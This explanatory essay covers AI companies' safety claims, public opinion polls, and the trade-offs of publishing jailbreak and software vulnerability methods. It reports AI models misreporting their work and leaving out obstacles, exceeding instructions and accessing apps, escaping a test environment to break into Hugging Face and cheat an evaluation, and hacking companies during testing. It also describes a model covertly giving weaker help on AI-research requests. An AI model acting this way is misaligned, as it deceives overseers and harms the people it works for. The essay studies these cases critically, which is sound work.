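Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, found it odd that anyone debated the decision, since nobody would ask whether a carmaker should sell a car whose brakes sometimes fail. His own research suggests that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, so a tendency to overstep might grow when many copies work together. But he conceded that OpenAI had not released enough information to tell how likely this model was to cause harm.

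Barez's request for oversight and Baronchelli's caveat concern the same problem. Companies publish system cards when they release models, so the public usually learns least about the models that a company considers too unsafe to sell. UK AISI and the testing organisation Apollo Research both contributed alignment tests to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), but for GPT-6.1 the public had only OpenAI's word and a general description of the faults. OpenAI could have answered much of the criticism by letting the same testers examine the cancelled model and publish their findings.

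### How to tell a warning from an advertisement

The accusation of publicity-seeking is about a company's motive for holding back a model. The decision is sincere if the company would have made it even if nobody ever heard about it, and promotional if the company would have made it for the attention even without believing in the danger. A decision can be both, since a company may believe that its model is dangerous and also be glad that saying so impresses investors.

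Evidence of a commercial motive is therefore weaker than critics suppose. In August 2026 OpenAI paused some work on its models over safety concerns, days after Anthropic insisted that its own measures were good enough to continue. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing for expected share offerings. That gives each a reason to manage its reputation. But OpenAI could have gained from looking careful and Anthropic from looking in control, so the motive is equally consistent with pausing and continuing.

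To learn whether a company was sincere, one has to look for things it would be likely to do if it were sincere and unlikely to do otherwise. In terms of probability,

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if sincere) / P(evidence if not sincere).

A costly decision should do more than a frightening press release to persuade people that a company is sincere, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a company is initially as likely to be sincere as insincere. A sincere company might announce that its model is dangerous 90% of the time, and an insincere one 80% of the time, because the announcement costs the company little and makes it look good. Hearing the announcement then raises the probability of sincerity only from 50% to about 53%. If a sincere company would cancel a finished product in such circumstances 30% of the time, and an insincere one 3% of the time, a cancellation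 would raise the probability from 50% to about 91%.

By this measure the GPT-6.1 decision looks better than the other two. OpenAI gave up an October launch, and Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, thought the company might otherwise have announced the model at its developer conference the next day. Having to admit that a new model was worse than an old one was also bad publicity.

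OpenAI may have given up less than it seems, though. Customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, and *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, another LessWrong post, had said that GPT-6.1 could be trained largely within a week. The decision also received publicity. The Journal broke the story before OpenAI confirmed it publicly, but its report included an interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems.

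Commercial interest could also explain why OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1. An assistant that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product that businesses would not want, and a company with no interest in public safety might have cancelled it for that reason alone. The motive makes little difference to the users who were spared the model, but it means the case is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do with a model that served its customers very well but endangered other people.

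The stated danger of GPT-2 and Mythos Preview was what the models could do, so any honest warning was bound to sound like a boast. In its system card for Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned yet, by a significant margin, and also said that it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released (summarised in the online notes *Section 4a*). Both can be true if a more capable model misbehaves less often but does more damage when it does. To a cynic, though, both claims make the model sound impressive.

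Companies can make such warnings more credible by committing themselves in advance. OpenAI's charter predated GPT-2, which counts slightly in the company's favour, but the charter said only that publishing would decline, not when. A numerical threshold set before testing and checked by an outsider would be much harder to adjust for publicity. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes OpenAI's phrase "didn't quite meet the bar", which doesn't specify what the bar was.

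The question became more pressing on November 17, seven weeks after the cancellation, when OpenAI published OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026)|its card for GPT-6.2, the company's next release.

According to the card's highlights, discussed in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. This omission resembles one of the two faults that led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1.

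OpenAI may have applied the same standard both times, if the fault was much milder in GPT-6.2. Or it may have found a second cancellation too expensive. Mowshowitz credited the company with reporting several unwelcome results plainly, but he already thought GPT-6 Astra was badly aligned, so he was not reassured that GPT-6.2 Astra matched it. He also noted that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests, which makes similar scores weaker evidence of similar alignment. Outsiders would need the scores of GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 on the same tests to find out whether OpenAI's standard changed.

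## What do users and the public make of safety claims?

Polls from 2025 and 2026 show that most Americans worry about AI, have little confidence in the companies that develop it and want the government to regulate it. None of the polls described here measured whether people believe a company when it says a new model is safer. Users who complain online do respond to particular announcements, but they are not a representative sample of the public.

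### Worry about AI

The Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, has asked people since 2021 how the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel. Its report *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) found that 52% of adults felt more concerned than excited, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. Pew questioned 3,488 people for this latest survey between June 22 and 28, 2026.

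The share who were mainly concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since then. Over those three years, neither safety announcements nor more powerful models have visibly changed the level of concern. The question may be too broad to pick up such effects, since people worried about jobs or faked videos have no reason to feel reassured when a classifier blocks more questions about nerve agents.

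Most adults surveyed also think AI is moving too fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 5,119 adults from February 17 to 23, 2026, in which 63% said AI was advancing too quickly, 2% said too slowly and 16% chose "not sure". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults by the polling centre AP-NORC from September 24 to 28, in which 64% said AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% said too slowly. Fable 5 was launched, withdrawn and restored between the two surveys, and the share who said "too quickly" barely changed.

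Many people fear the kinds of misuse that safeguards are meant to prevent. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) of 1,690 adults on June 18 and 19, 51% were very concerned about large AI-assisted cyberattacks on targets such as hospitals and power grids, and 10% were not at all concerned. For AI helping to develop biological or chemical weapons, the figures were 48% and 13%. About as many people, 47%, were very concerned about job loss.

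### Trust in the companies

Pew's February survey asked how much confidence people had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Gottfried and colleagues report that 33% had at least some confidence, while 59% had not too much or none, the same share as when Pew asked the question in August 2024. There was no meaningful gap between the parties two years ago, but now 65% of Democrats lack confidence in the companies, compared with 53% of Republicans.

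Gallup and Bentley University ask a broader question: "How much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" (Bentley University, *Business in Society Report 2026*, 2026). That includes a bank with a chatbot as well as the company that built the model. In a survey of 3,270 adults conducted from May 4 to 11, 27% answered "a lot" or "some", down from 31% a year earlier (Gallup, *Americans Cool Toward AI*, 2026). Trust fell most among adults under 30, from 30% to 20%, although young people use AI more than older adults do. Overall trust is still higher than in 2023, when it was 21% (Gallup, *Trust in Businesses' Use of AI Improves Slightly*, 2025).

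In a survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used. That figure doesn't measure how many people believe Anthropic's system cards, because a person could doubt that companies should make such decisions alone and still believe a particular test result.

Verasight came closest to asking about a safety claim. In June, while Fable 5 was offline because of the export-control dispute, it asked people whom they trusted more "to determine whether the model is safe". The US government got 30% and Anthropic 14%, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. The question compared trust in two institutions, so people who chose the government may still have thought Anthropic's evidence was good. The large undecided group is probably the more important result. In February only 6% of adults used Claude,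 so most people had no experience of its safeguards.

Verasight also asked about the regulations that AI companies have proposed for their own industry. Of those surveyed, 43% thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, 9% thought they were mainly meant to protect the public, and 15% thought they were meant to do both equally. The rest were unsure. This suspicion is about lobbying, but some of it probably carries over to announcements about safer products.

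### Support for rules and outside tests

Far more people support regulation than know about the disputes. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* also reports that 72% thought independent experts should test AI systems before release, 48% thought the government should, and 37% thought each company should. People could choose more than one answer, so many who wanted independent experts to run tests may have wanted companies to run them too.

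Verasight found even more support a year later. In its survey, 89% supported requiring companies to publish the safety-test results for their most powerful systems, and the same share supported requiring independent review before release. About 80% would let the federal government block a system found to pose a risk. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) shows that the answer choices ranged from strong support to strong opposition, with no "not sure" option. More than half of the same people chose "not sure" when asked about Anthropic, so some of the 89% may have had no firm opinion and agreed because the proposal sounded sensible.

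In May 2026, Johns Hopkins University published a SurveyUSA poll of 2,122 adults recruited online between April 29 and May 4. About 70% wanted the right to deal with a human instead of AI in medical, legal, educational and government settings, and CyberScoop reports that 75% wanted laws requiring companies to disclose when people are talking to a chatbot. These rules concern everyday dealings with AI rather than jailbreaks. Christopher Honey, a neuroscientist at the university, said in the Daily Caller News Foundation's *Americans Really Want More AI Regulations* that he was surprised that daily users and people who view AI positively also wanted regulation. Support for regulation is therefore weak evidence that someone is hostile to AI.

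The public also doubts the government's ability to regulate AI. In Pew's February survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the US government would do so effectively, up from 62% in 2024, while 59% doubted the companies. But when Verasight asked who should generally have the final say in disputes over safety, 49% chose the government and 15% the companies. People may expect the government to regulate badly but still think it is the right body to do it.

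### What people argue online

Posts on social media and programmers' forums are useful for finding out which arguments people make, and those arguments can be checked against evidence. But the posts can't show how common an opinion is, because people choose whether to post and the sites favour posts that provoke a reaction.

The familiar argument that the whole field of AI safety has failed because people keep jailbreaking new models relies on screenshots of successful attacks. These screenshots are a poor measure of how good a safeguard is, because people who fail to break a model rarely post about it. Suppose 10,000 people attack a new model and each has a 0.5% chance of success, which makes it practically certain that at least one will succeed. If the company makes the model ten times harder to break, each person's chance falls to 0.05%, but the probability that at least one succeeds is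 still above 99%. A reader who sees only a screenshot of one success would not notice the improvement.

Critics are right that nobody has produced a model that can't be broken, and a company that promised one would deserve ridicule. But Anthropic and OpenAI now promise to delay attackers, and a jailbreak posted a day after launch refutes that only if it was easy to find and gives substantial help. The UK AI Security Institute's timed tests are a better measure of delay, and they show improvement, at least on biology.

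Others complain that safeguards mostly punish honest users. They are probably right about who gets blocked, even when the classifier is good, because attackers are rare. If 100 of a million requests are malicious, a classifier that catches 95 of them and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest will stop about 1,000 innocent requests, so more than nine in ten of the requests it blocks are innocent. Whether this is justified depends on what the 95 attackers would have done and how much the honest users lose. A minute spent rewording a question is a small loss if the safeguard prevents a serious attack, but it is wasted if the attackers could have got the answer from another model.

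The third recurring argument is that companies exaggerate danger to make their products sound impressive. Warnings sometimes double as promotion, but the incidents of July 2026 are hard to explain as advertising because no company gains by telling customers about them. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to cheat on an internal evaluation, and Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that both companies had been running the models without safeguards they use in public products.

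The incidents support a different complaint, though. Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argued at a briefing in September that the evaluations companies publish before a release may not represent how the models have been used. A company can truthfully report that its classifiers stop nearly all hacking requests from the public while its own staff run the same model with the classifiers off. Readers who think the report describes the model, rather than one product built on it, will feel misled when they find out.

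The first and third arguments are also hard to reconcile. If the danger is mostly invented, it hardly matters that the safeguards can be bypassed. A critic can consistently hold that companies overstate both the danger and the protection, but then the persistent jailbreaks are evidence that companies exaggerate and don't show that the public is at risk.

### Security workers and Fable 5

Many of the people most annoyed by Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards worked in cybersecurity. On the day it launched, IT and security workers reported online that they couldn't get the model to do basic defensive tasks. The open letter against the export controls, which CyberScoop quotes, called the model's guardrails notoriously oversensitive compared with those of other leading models and "a source of humor in the cyber community on launch day".

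Anthropic did not really dispute this. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Dianne Na Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, had acknowledged at launch that the safeguards would block some harmless requests at first. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

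Blocked users were better off than if they had been refused outright, because the weaker Opus 4.8 answered instead and a notice told them so. That may have been good enough for a routine repair, but it didn't help someone who had chosen Fable 5 because the older model couldn't solve the problem. Large organisations could apply for Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, so the blocks probably fell hardest on small firms and independent researchers who had little chance of being accepted.

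The evidence doesn't include the share of legitimate security requests that the classifiers blocked, preferably measured on real work that security professionals had tried to do. Jokes and a letter are not enough to estimate that share. Anthropic estimated that fewer than 5% of sessions triggered the switch, but that figure covers all users and includes requests that the classifiers were right to stop.

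Anthropic later loosened its blocking on biology and tightened it on hacking. Its large cut to the biology blocks in August suggests that much of the early blocking had been unnecessary. It had already added the hacking classifier that helped to end the export controls, and warned that programmers would see more false alarms. Users were complaining about blocks on both subjects, but the government was pushing for stricter blocking on hacking.

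### The limits users couldn't see

A paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card disclosed that the model would give deliberately weaker help when it detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Users saw a notice when their questions about hacking or biology were blocked, but the card described this intervention as "not visible to the user", so a researcher could receive a worse answer without knowing it. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

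Critics responded within hours, including some who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage" and wrote that it greatly strengthened the argument that AI safety was hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "anti-science". Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. He argued that this would increase Anthropic's power without stopping AI from advancing.

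Calling the policy "secret" was only partly fair, since Anthropic had published it but hidden each use of it. Hiding each use made the small percentage less reassuring than it looked. An AI researcher whose code failed could not tell whether the model had made an ordinary mistake or Anthropic had limited its answer, so every answer on the subject was in doubt, including those Anthropic had not limited. Anyone measuring Fable 5's ability to do AI research would also have got a score that was too low, with nothing in the answers to show why.

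On June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic told Goldman that it would make the restriction visible. A spokesperson apologised and admitted that the company had struck the wrong balance. Flagged requests would now go openly to Opus 4.8, as flagged requests about hacking and biology already did, and developers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal.

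*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) also quotes Anthropic's explanation for hiding the limits. The company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. An invisible one can be targeted more narrowly, which let the company launch quickly with very few false alarms. This reasoning is partly sound, because an attacker who sees a block knows to try something else, and automated attackers do this. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the visible version.

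Still, most people would rather put up with an occasional mistaken refusal than wonder whether a tool is quietly failing them. With a visible block, an honest user can complain, reword the request or go to a competitor. Willison welcomed the change but thought Anthropic should drop this category of restriction. His objection remains after the apology, because openness resolves only how Anthropic applies the limit, not whether a company should limit research that might compete with its own.

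### ChatGPT and people in distress

Families had blamed ChatGPT for encouraging delusions and suicide, and OpenAI had made it more restrictive. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and would relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said that verified adults would be able to get erotica from December.

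Thirteen days later, OpenAI published figures in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts to update GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and said the update had reduced unsatisfactory responses by 65% to 80%. The table shows how many users each problem affected and how often answers met OpenAI's standards in a test of difficult conversations.

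| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Earlier GPT-5 | Updated GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 27% | 92% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 77% | 91% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 50% | 97% |

ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. OpenAI had picked hard cases for its test, so the 91% does not mean that one suicidal user in eleven got a bad answer. Ordinary conversations should go better. Announcements of large improvements often also show how poorly the previous version did. In this case, the model people had been using since August met OpenAI's own standard in barely a quarter of the difficult conversations about psychosis or mania.

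OpenAI wrote the standards, and an automated grader produced the scores in the table. Clinicians also compared the new model's answers with those of the older GPT-4o and found 39% to 52% fewer unsatisfactory ones. This gain is smaller than the one in the table, but the evidence for it is better, although the clinicians agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. All of these results measure whether answers follow good practice, not whether users were safer after reading them. OpenAI would have needed to follow up with users to learn that.

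In a New York Times essay the day after OpenAI published the figures, Steven Adler, who had led product safety at the company before leaving in 2024, argued that people deserved more than its word that it had fixed the problem, and told it to "prove it". He noted that OpenAI had given the share of users in distress but not the figures for earlier months, and wanted it to publish such numbers regularly.

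Adler's request was reasonable, but a trend in distress alone would not show whether the claim was true. The share of suicidal users could stay the same while ChatGPT answered them much better, or it could fall because unhappy people had stopped using it. The trend would be most useful for noticing if an update made matters worse. To check the claimed improvement, outsiders would need to grade a random sample of real conversations from before and after the update, which raises privacy problems.

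The claim matters to many people who would not consider themselves patients. Gottfried and colleagues found in Pew's February 2026 survey that 10% of American adults used chatbots for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship.

Several states have sued OpenAI, alleging that it presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. Florida sued in June 2026 and eight more state attorneys general followed on October 14, as Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states also allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits.

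These are allegations, and even a proven case may be weak evidence about the October 2025 claim. A conversation from before the update can't show that the update failed, and a terrible one could still happen afterwards even if bad answers had become less common. But the states are challenging how OpenAI described its product, and a court can order a company to hand over internal test results and messages. If the cases reach that stage, the evidence Adler asked for may become public even if OpenAI doesn't publish it.

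## Does publishing an attack method help attackers more than defenders?

Publishing an attack method tends to help attackers more when many of them could use it but wouldn't have found it themselves, and defenders more when they can fix the weakness quickly. Security researchers have debated this trade-off for decades, mostly for ordinary software, and their evidence is a useful but imperfect guide to jailbreaks.

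### Who gains from a published method?

Two Oxford researchers, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), set out the factors that affect whether publication helps attackers more than defenders in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. They wrote after the dispute over GPT-2 and addressed any AI research that people could misuse, such as programs that write fake news, not just jailbreaks. They considered only security, so research that helps attackers on balance might still be worth publishing for its other benefits.

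Publishing an attack method does little to help attackers if they would have discovered it themselves or learned it from one another anyway. Researchers often also justify publishing by saying that a rival group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe reject this justification and suggest that researchers ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

To benefit from a publication, attackers must also find it, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires. Some publications include working code that leaves the reader almost nothing to do, while others supply only one of the many ideas an attack needs. Even defensive research can help attackers, since they can learn what to avoid from a description of a detector.

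Publishing an attack method most helps people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it, which Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made code also helps people with very little skill. A jailbreak prompt that works when pasted in helps almost anyone with an account, whereas a paper explaining why a type of jailbreak works mainly helps people who could build one from the explanation.

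Defenders may also know about the weakness already. A warning is most useful when a system has many hidden flaws, and least useful when there is only one way to misuse it and everyone can see it. In the second case, the warning's value depends on whether a remedy exists and how many more people start looking for one. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. He admitted that the only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and locksmiths called him irresponsible.

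Lastly, a fix has to reach everyone at risk. A company can change its own website almost immediately, but landlords would have to replace their locks building by building.

### Why software may be a poor guide to AI

For ordinary software, Shevlane and Dafoe think it often makes sense to tell the maker about a flaw before publishing it. Programmers can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many computers install it automatically. Finding a software flaw is also easier than making a scientific discovery, so attackers may well know about the flaw already.

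They complained that AI researchers had borrowed the conclusion without checking whether those conditions held. For example, one of the Brown University students who copied GPT-2 criticised OpenAI's delay of several months because software researchers often wait only about a month.

Their main worry was that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits, which nobody can patch. Criminals had recently faked a chief executive's voice over the phone to steal money. This worked because people trust a familiar voice, and they would lose a lot if they stopped. Software that detects fake voices might help, but people would have to run it on private calls and tolerate false alarms.

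Attackers can also adapt to detectors. The University of Washington team that built Grover, a program that writes fake news articles, discarded the articles its own detector caught and found the remaining ones harder to detect. Defenders are often companies such as Facebook, which employ enough AI researchers to make many of the discoveries themselves, so they may learn less from a publication than attackers do. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

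That conclusion doesn't transfer directly to jailbreaks, which resemble software flaws in some respects. The table applies the same factors to them.

| Factor | Flaw in ordinary software | Jailbreak of a model on its maker's computers | Jailbreak of a downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would attackers find it anyway? | Often | Skilled ones might find it or something similar | They hardly need it, since they can remove the refusals |
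| Can they use it? | Easily, if someone publishes working code | Easily, if someone publishes the full prompt | Easily, if someone publishes the full prompt |
| Can defenders fix it? | Usually, and completely | They can usually block the known version, but the weakness behind it may remain | Not in copies that people already have |
| How fast does the fix spread? | As fast as owners install it | At once, to every user | It doesn't |

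A company that hosts a model can protect all its users by changing one classifier, which is faster than almost any software patch. But a patch normally fixes a software flaw permanently, while public jailbreaks that FAR.AI reworded still worked on Grok and Gemini hundreds of times.

### A simple model of the harm

An invented example shows how these factors trade off. Suppose that attackers do harm at a rate of a per day while a method is secret and b per day once it is public. A fix takes t_s days if the method stays secret and t_p days after publication. Total harm is then a·t_s with secrecy and b·t_p with publication, so publication lowers it if

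b·t_p < a·t_s.

Suppose attackers do 1 unit of harm per day while a method is secret and 5 units per day once it is published, and that a fix takes 100 days under secrecy but 10 days after publication. Secrecy then leads to 100 units of harm and publication to 50. With the other numbers unchanged, publication would do more harm than secrecy if the fix took more than 20 days, or if attackers did more than 10 units of harm per day after publication.

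With ordinary software, the patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can attack anyone who hasn't installed it. If users take another 30 days to install the patch, at the higher rate that adds 150 units whether or not the finder published, bringing the totals to 250 and 200. A company that fixes a hosted model avoids this phase because it makes the change on its own computers, so attackers never receive a patch to study.

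The example assumes that the maker works much faster under public pressure. If a private report would also produce a fix in 10 days, total harm would be 10 units, far less than under either alternative. The case for immediate publication is therefore strongest when the maker ignores private reports or has no way to receive them.

Suppose nobody can fix the flaw, because it is in a model whose weights people have already downloaded. The harm continues until they stop using the model, say for 1,000 days. Secrecy leads to 1,000 units of harm and publication to 5,000. Publication can't lead to an earlier fix, so it lowers the harm from this model only if it makes b smaller than a, for instance by persuading a hospital not to let the model read email from strangers. Publication may also help developers build a better successor, which this example doesn't count.

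But a fivefold increase is probably too high for a jailbreak of such a model, because people who want harmful answers can train the refusals away and gain little from another jailbreak prompt. If publication raises the daily harm by only 5%, the total rises from 1,000 to 1,050. In prompt injection, however, the attacker targets someone else's copy and can't retrain it, so a published method might make a large difference. The person running that copy can still add filters or restrict what the assistant may do.

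### Would attackers have found the flaw?

The example also assumes that some attackers already have the method. If none do, a is zero and secrecy has no downside until somebody rediscovers the method. Rescorla based an argument against routine disclosure on this point in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004).

He compared the cost of break-ins after disclosure, C_pub, with the extra cost of a period in which attackers exploit the flaw secretly, C_priv. Disclosure leads to C_pub for certain. Silence leads to both costs, but only if an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p. Disclosure therefore reduces the expected cost only if

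p·(C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.

If the secret period costs a fifth as much as the public one, p has to be above 83%.

To estimate p, Rescorla studied how quickly people found flaws in particular software releases. If researchers were using up the supply of flaws, they should have found fewer as a release aged. He could not rule out that the rate stayed constant. In that case, the supply might be practically endless, and an attacker would be very unlikely to find the same flaw as a researcher. Disclosure would then mostly cause break-ins that would not otherwise have happened.

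Rescorla thought delaying harm had some value even if attackers would eventually find every flaw. He discounted future harm by 3% a year and calculated that publishing would be justified only if discovery by attackers were about 12% more harmful than disclosure. He doubted it was that much more harmful, because administrators soon notice heavy secret exploitation, while many take months to install a patch.

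Rescorla's critics disputed the assumption that people find flaws more or less at random. One wrote on a mailing list that, in his experience, researchers tend to find the same bugs, and Rescorla conceded that this was an open question. Franz objected on another list that one major flaw can cost as much as thousands or even millions of minor ones, so a calculation that treats all flaws alike proves little.

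Better data partly contradicted Rescorla. In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Ozment and Schechter traced 140 flaws over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers emphasise security. Of these, 87 had been in the code from the start of the study, and reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half to 28 in the second. Using a statistical model, Ozment and Schechter estimated that researchers had found about two thirds of all the flaws present at the start. Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the study to 2020 and added the Firefox browser in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox’s Security Improve with Time?*, and found that both programs became more secure with age.

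So the supply of flaws can shrink, at least in carefully maintained software, but it shrinks slowly. People took more than two and a half years to report half of the old OpenBSD flaws that came to light. Ozment and Schechter also couldn't measure how hard people were looking, so some of the decline may reflect a loss of interest. Neither study counted break-ins, so they support finding and fixing flaws more directly than publishing them.

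Nobody has shown that the supply of jailbreaks is shrinking. The UK AI Security Institute has kept finding new ones after companies blocked the old ones, which suggests that attackers would rarely find exactly the same prompt as a researcher. But FAR.AI assembled its universal jailbreaks from mostly public techniques. Attackers could combine those techniques too, so they might rediscover the idea behind a jailbreak even if they didn't find the same prompt.

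Rescorla's argument covered only the routine publication of new examples of known types of flaw, and he thought research into new types might well be worthwhile. By the same reasoning, a paper that reveals a new kind of jailbreak is easier to justify than a post with one more working prompt. He also noted that the calculation changes if a maker can fix a flaw without disclosing it. This was difficult with the software of his time, because attackers could study the patch, but it is normal for a hosted model.

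### What attackers did before and after disclosure

A zero-day attack exploits a flaw before it is publicly disclosed. In *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, Bilge and Dumitraș (2013) summarise their 2012 study of such attacks, which used records from 11 million computers running Symantec's security software. They took malicious files since linked to known flaws and looked for copies downloaded before those flaws were disclosed.

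*Empirical Study of Zero-Day Attacks* identified 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before the flaws were publicly disclosed, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, with a median of eight months. These durations are lower bounds, since an attack may have begun before it showed up in the records. Secrecy had not protected the victims of these attacks, because the attackers already knew about the flaws.

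Disclosure nevertheless made attacks far more common, increasing their volume by as much as 100,000 times. Before disclosure, attacks using 15 of the 18 flaws had affected fewer than 1,000 of the computers in the study, so most attackers with a secret method used it sparingly.

With a secret period of 312 days and a thousandfold rise in daily harm, the simple model implies that publication helps only if the fix arrives within about seven and a half hours. But attack volume is a poor measure of harm. Some of the new malicious files were probably repackaged copies, and many attacks after disclosure would have hit computers that were already patched. A few secret attacks on carefully chosen companies may also do more damage than thousands of indiscriminate ones.

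How much attackers gain depends on what is published. Rescorla cites earlier research that found break-ins were relatively rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw, but rose dramatically once they had a tool to exploit it. Kenna Security's *Responsible Exposure?* reports that attackers gain 47 days on average when exploit code comes out before a patch. Kenna sells software for deciding which flaws to fix first, so it has an interest in the subject, but its finding agrees with the earlier research.

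Attackers may now rely less on disclosure. According to Critical Start's *Understanding and Defending Against Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, Google counted 90 zero-day flaws that attackers exploited in 2025, 15% more than in 2024, and exploitation now begins on average seven days before disclosure. This average includes only exploited flaws, so it doesn't mean that attackers already know about most flaws.

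### The PHP leak

Details of two critical flaws in the programming language PHP leaked in October 2026, shortly before the patches were due. An estimated 70% of websites use PHP, and the flaws could let a stranger run code on a web server without logging in.

One of the flaws had already been kept secret for a long time. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that, according to the PHP Foundation, it dates back to a security audit in 2024. The developers knew of no way to use it to take over a server, and they feared that a fix would break other people's software. Work on a fix stalled and restarted over many months, until a review by AI companies in August 2026 caused alarm.

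Advocates of publication complain about this kind of delay. A public report in 2024 would probably have made the developers act faster. But it might also have led an attacker to work out the takeover, which the developers hadn't found, while the developers still couldn't agree on a repair.

The leak came much later, when the patches were nearly ready. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) describes how the embargo, the agreement to keep quiet until the release, collapsed on October 20. An anonymous post appeared on a programmers' forum, screenshots spread on social media, and a security company then publicly confirmed that the flaws were real. PHP moved the release up from October 22 to October 21.

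In the simple model, the leak replaced about two more days of secrecy with about one day of publicity. That would have reduced harm only if publicity less than doubled the daily damage, which seems unlikely for flaws this serious. The leak warned website owners, and companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline on October 21. But the planned announcement would also have warned them, with better information. Daubois writes that the rumours were right about the severity but wrong about most of the details, and left out the temporary protection that would have helped.

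Some attackers may not have needed the leak. Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws on October 17, three days before the public leak according to Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026), and four days before the patches according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026). The date alone doesn't show whether the attacker discovered the flaws independently or heard about them from someone bound by the embargo. *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), a report from OffSeq, a security company that runs decoy servers, dates the company's first recorded attempt to about 16 hours before the patch. OffSeq saw attempts from nine internet addresses within 48 hours, though it began observing only on the day of the leak.

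Evidence of early attacks was also central to a dispute about Chainguard, a company that supplies software packages. *PHP Foundation Says Chainguard Broke Security Embargo Ahead of Emergency Patches* (Gooding, 2026) reports the foundation's accusation that Chainguard released fixes too soon. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks had justified the early release. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, found those reports unconvincing and called the decision wrong.

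Lorenc's principle is sound, since secrecy protects people much less once attackers have the method. Rescorla made the same exception. But an early fix protects only the customers who receive it and may show attackers where to look in everyone else's software, so a company needs good evidence before it acts on that principle. Amazon's finding gives Lorenc's position some support, but one attempt against a decoy doesn't show that attacks are widespread.

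The damage after the patches is hard to judge. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that "mass activity" began shortly after the release. But many attempts can lead to few break-ins, and OffSeq's decoys could record only attempts, not whether they would have worked on a real server. The case therefore shows how quickly attackers react to a leak, though we can't tell from it how much harm this leak added.

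### Who has misused jailbroken models?

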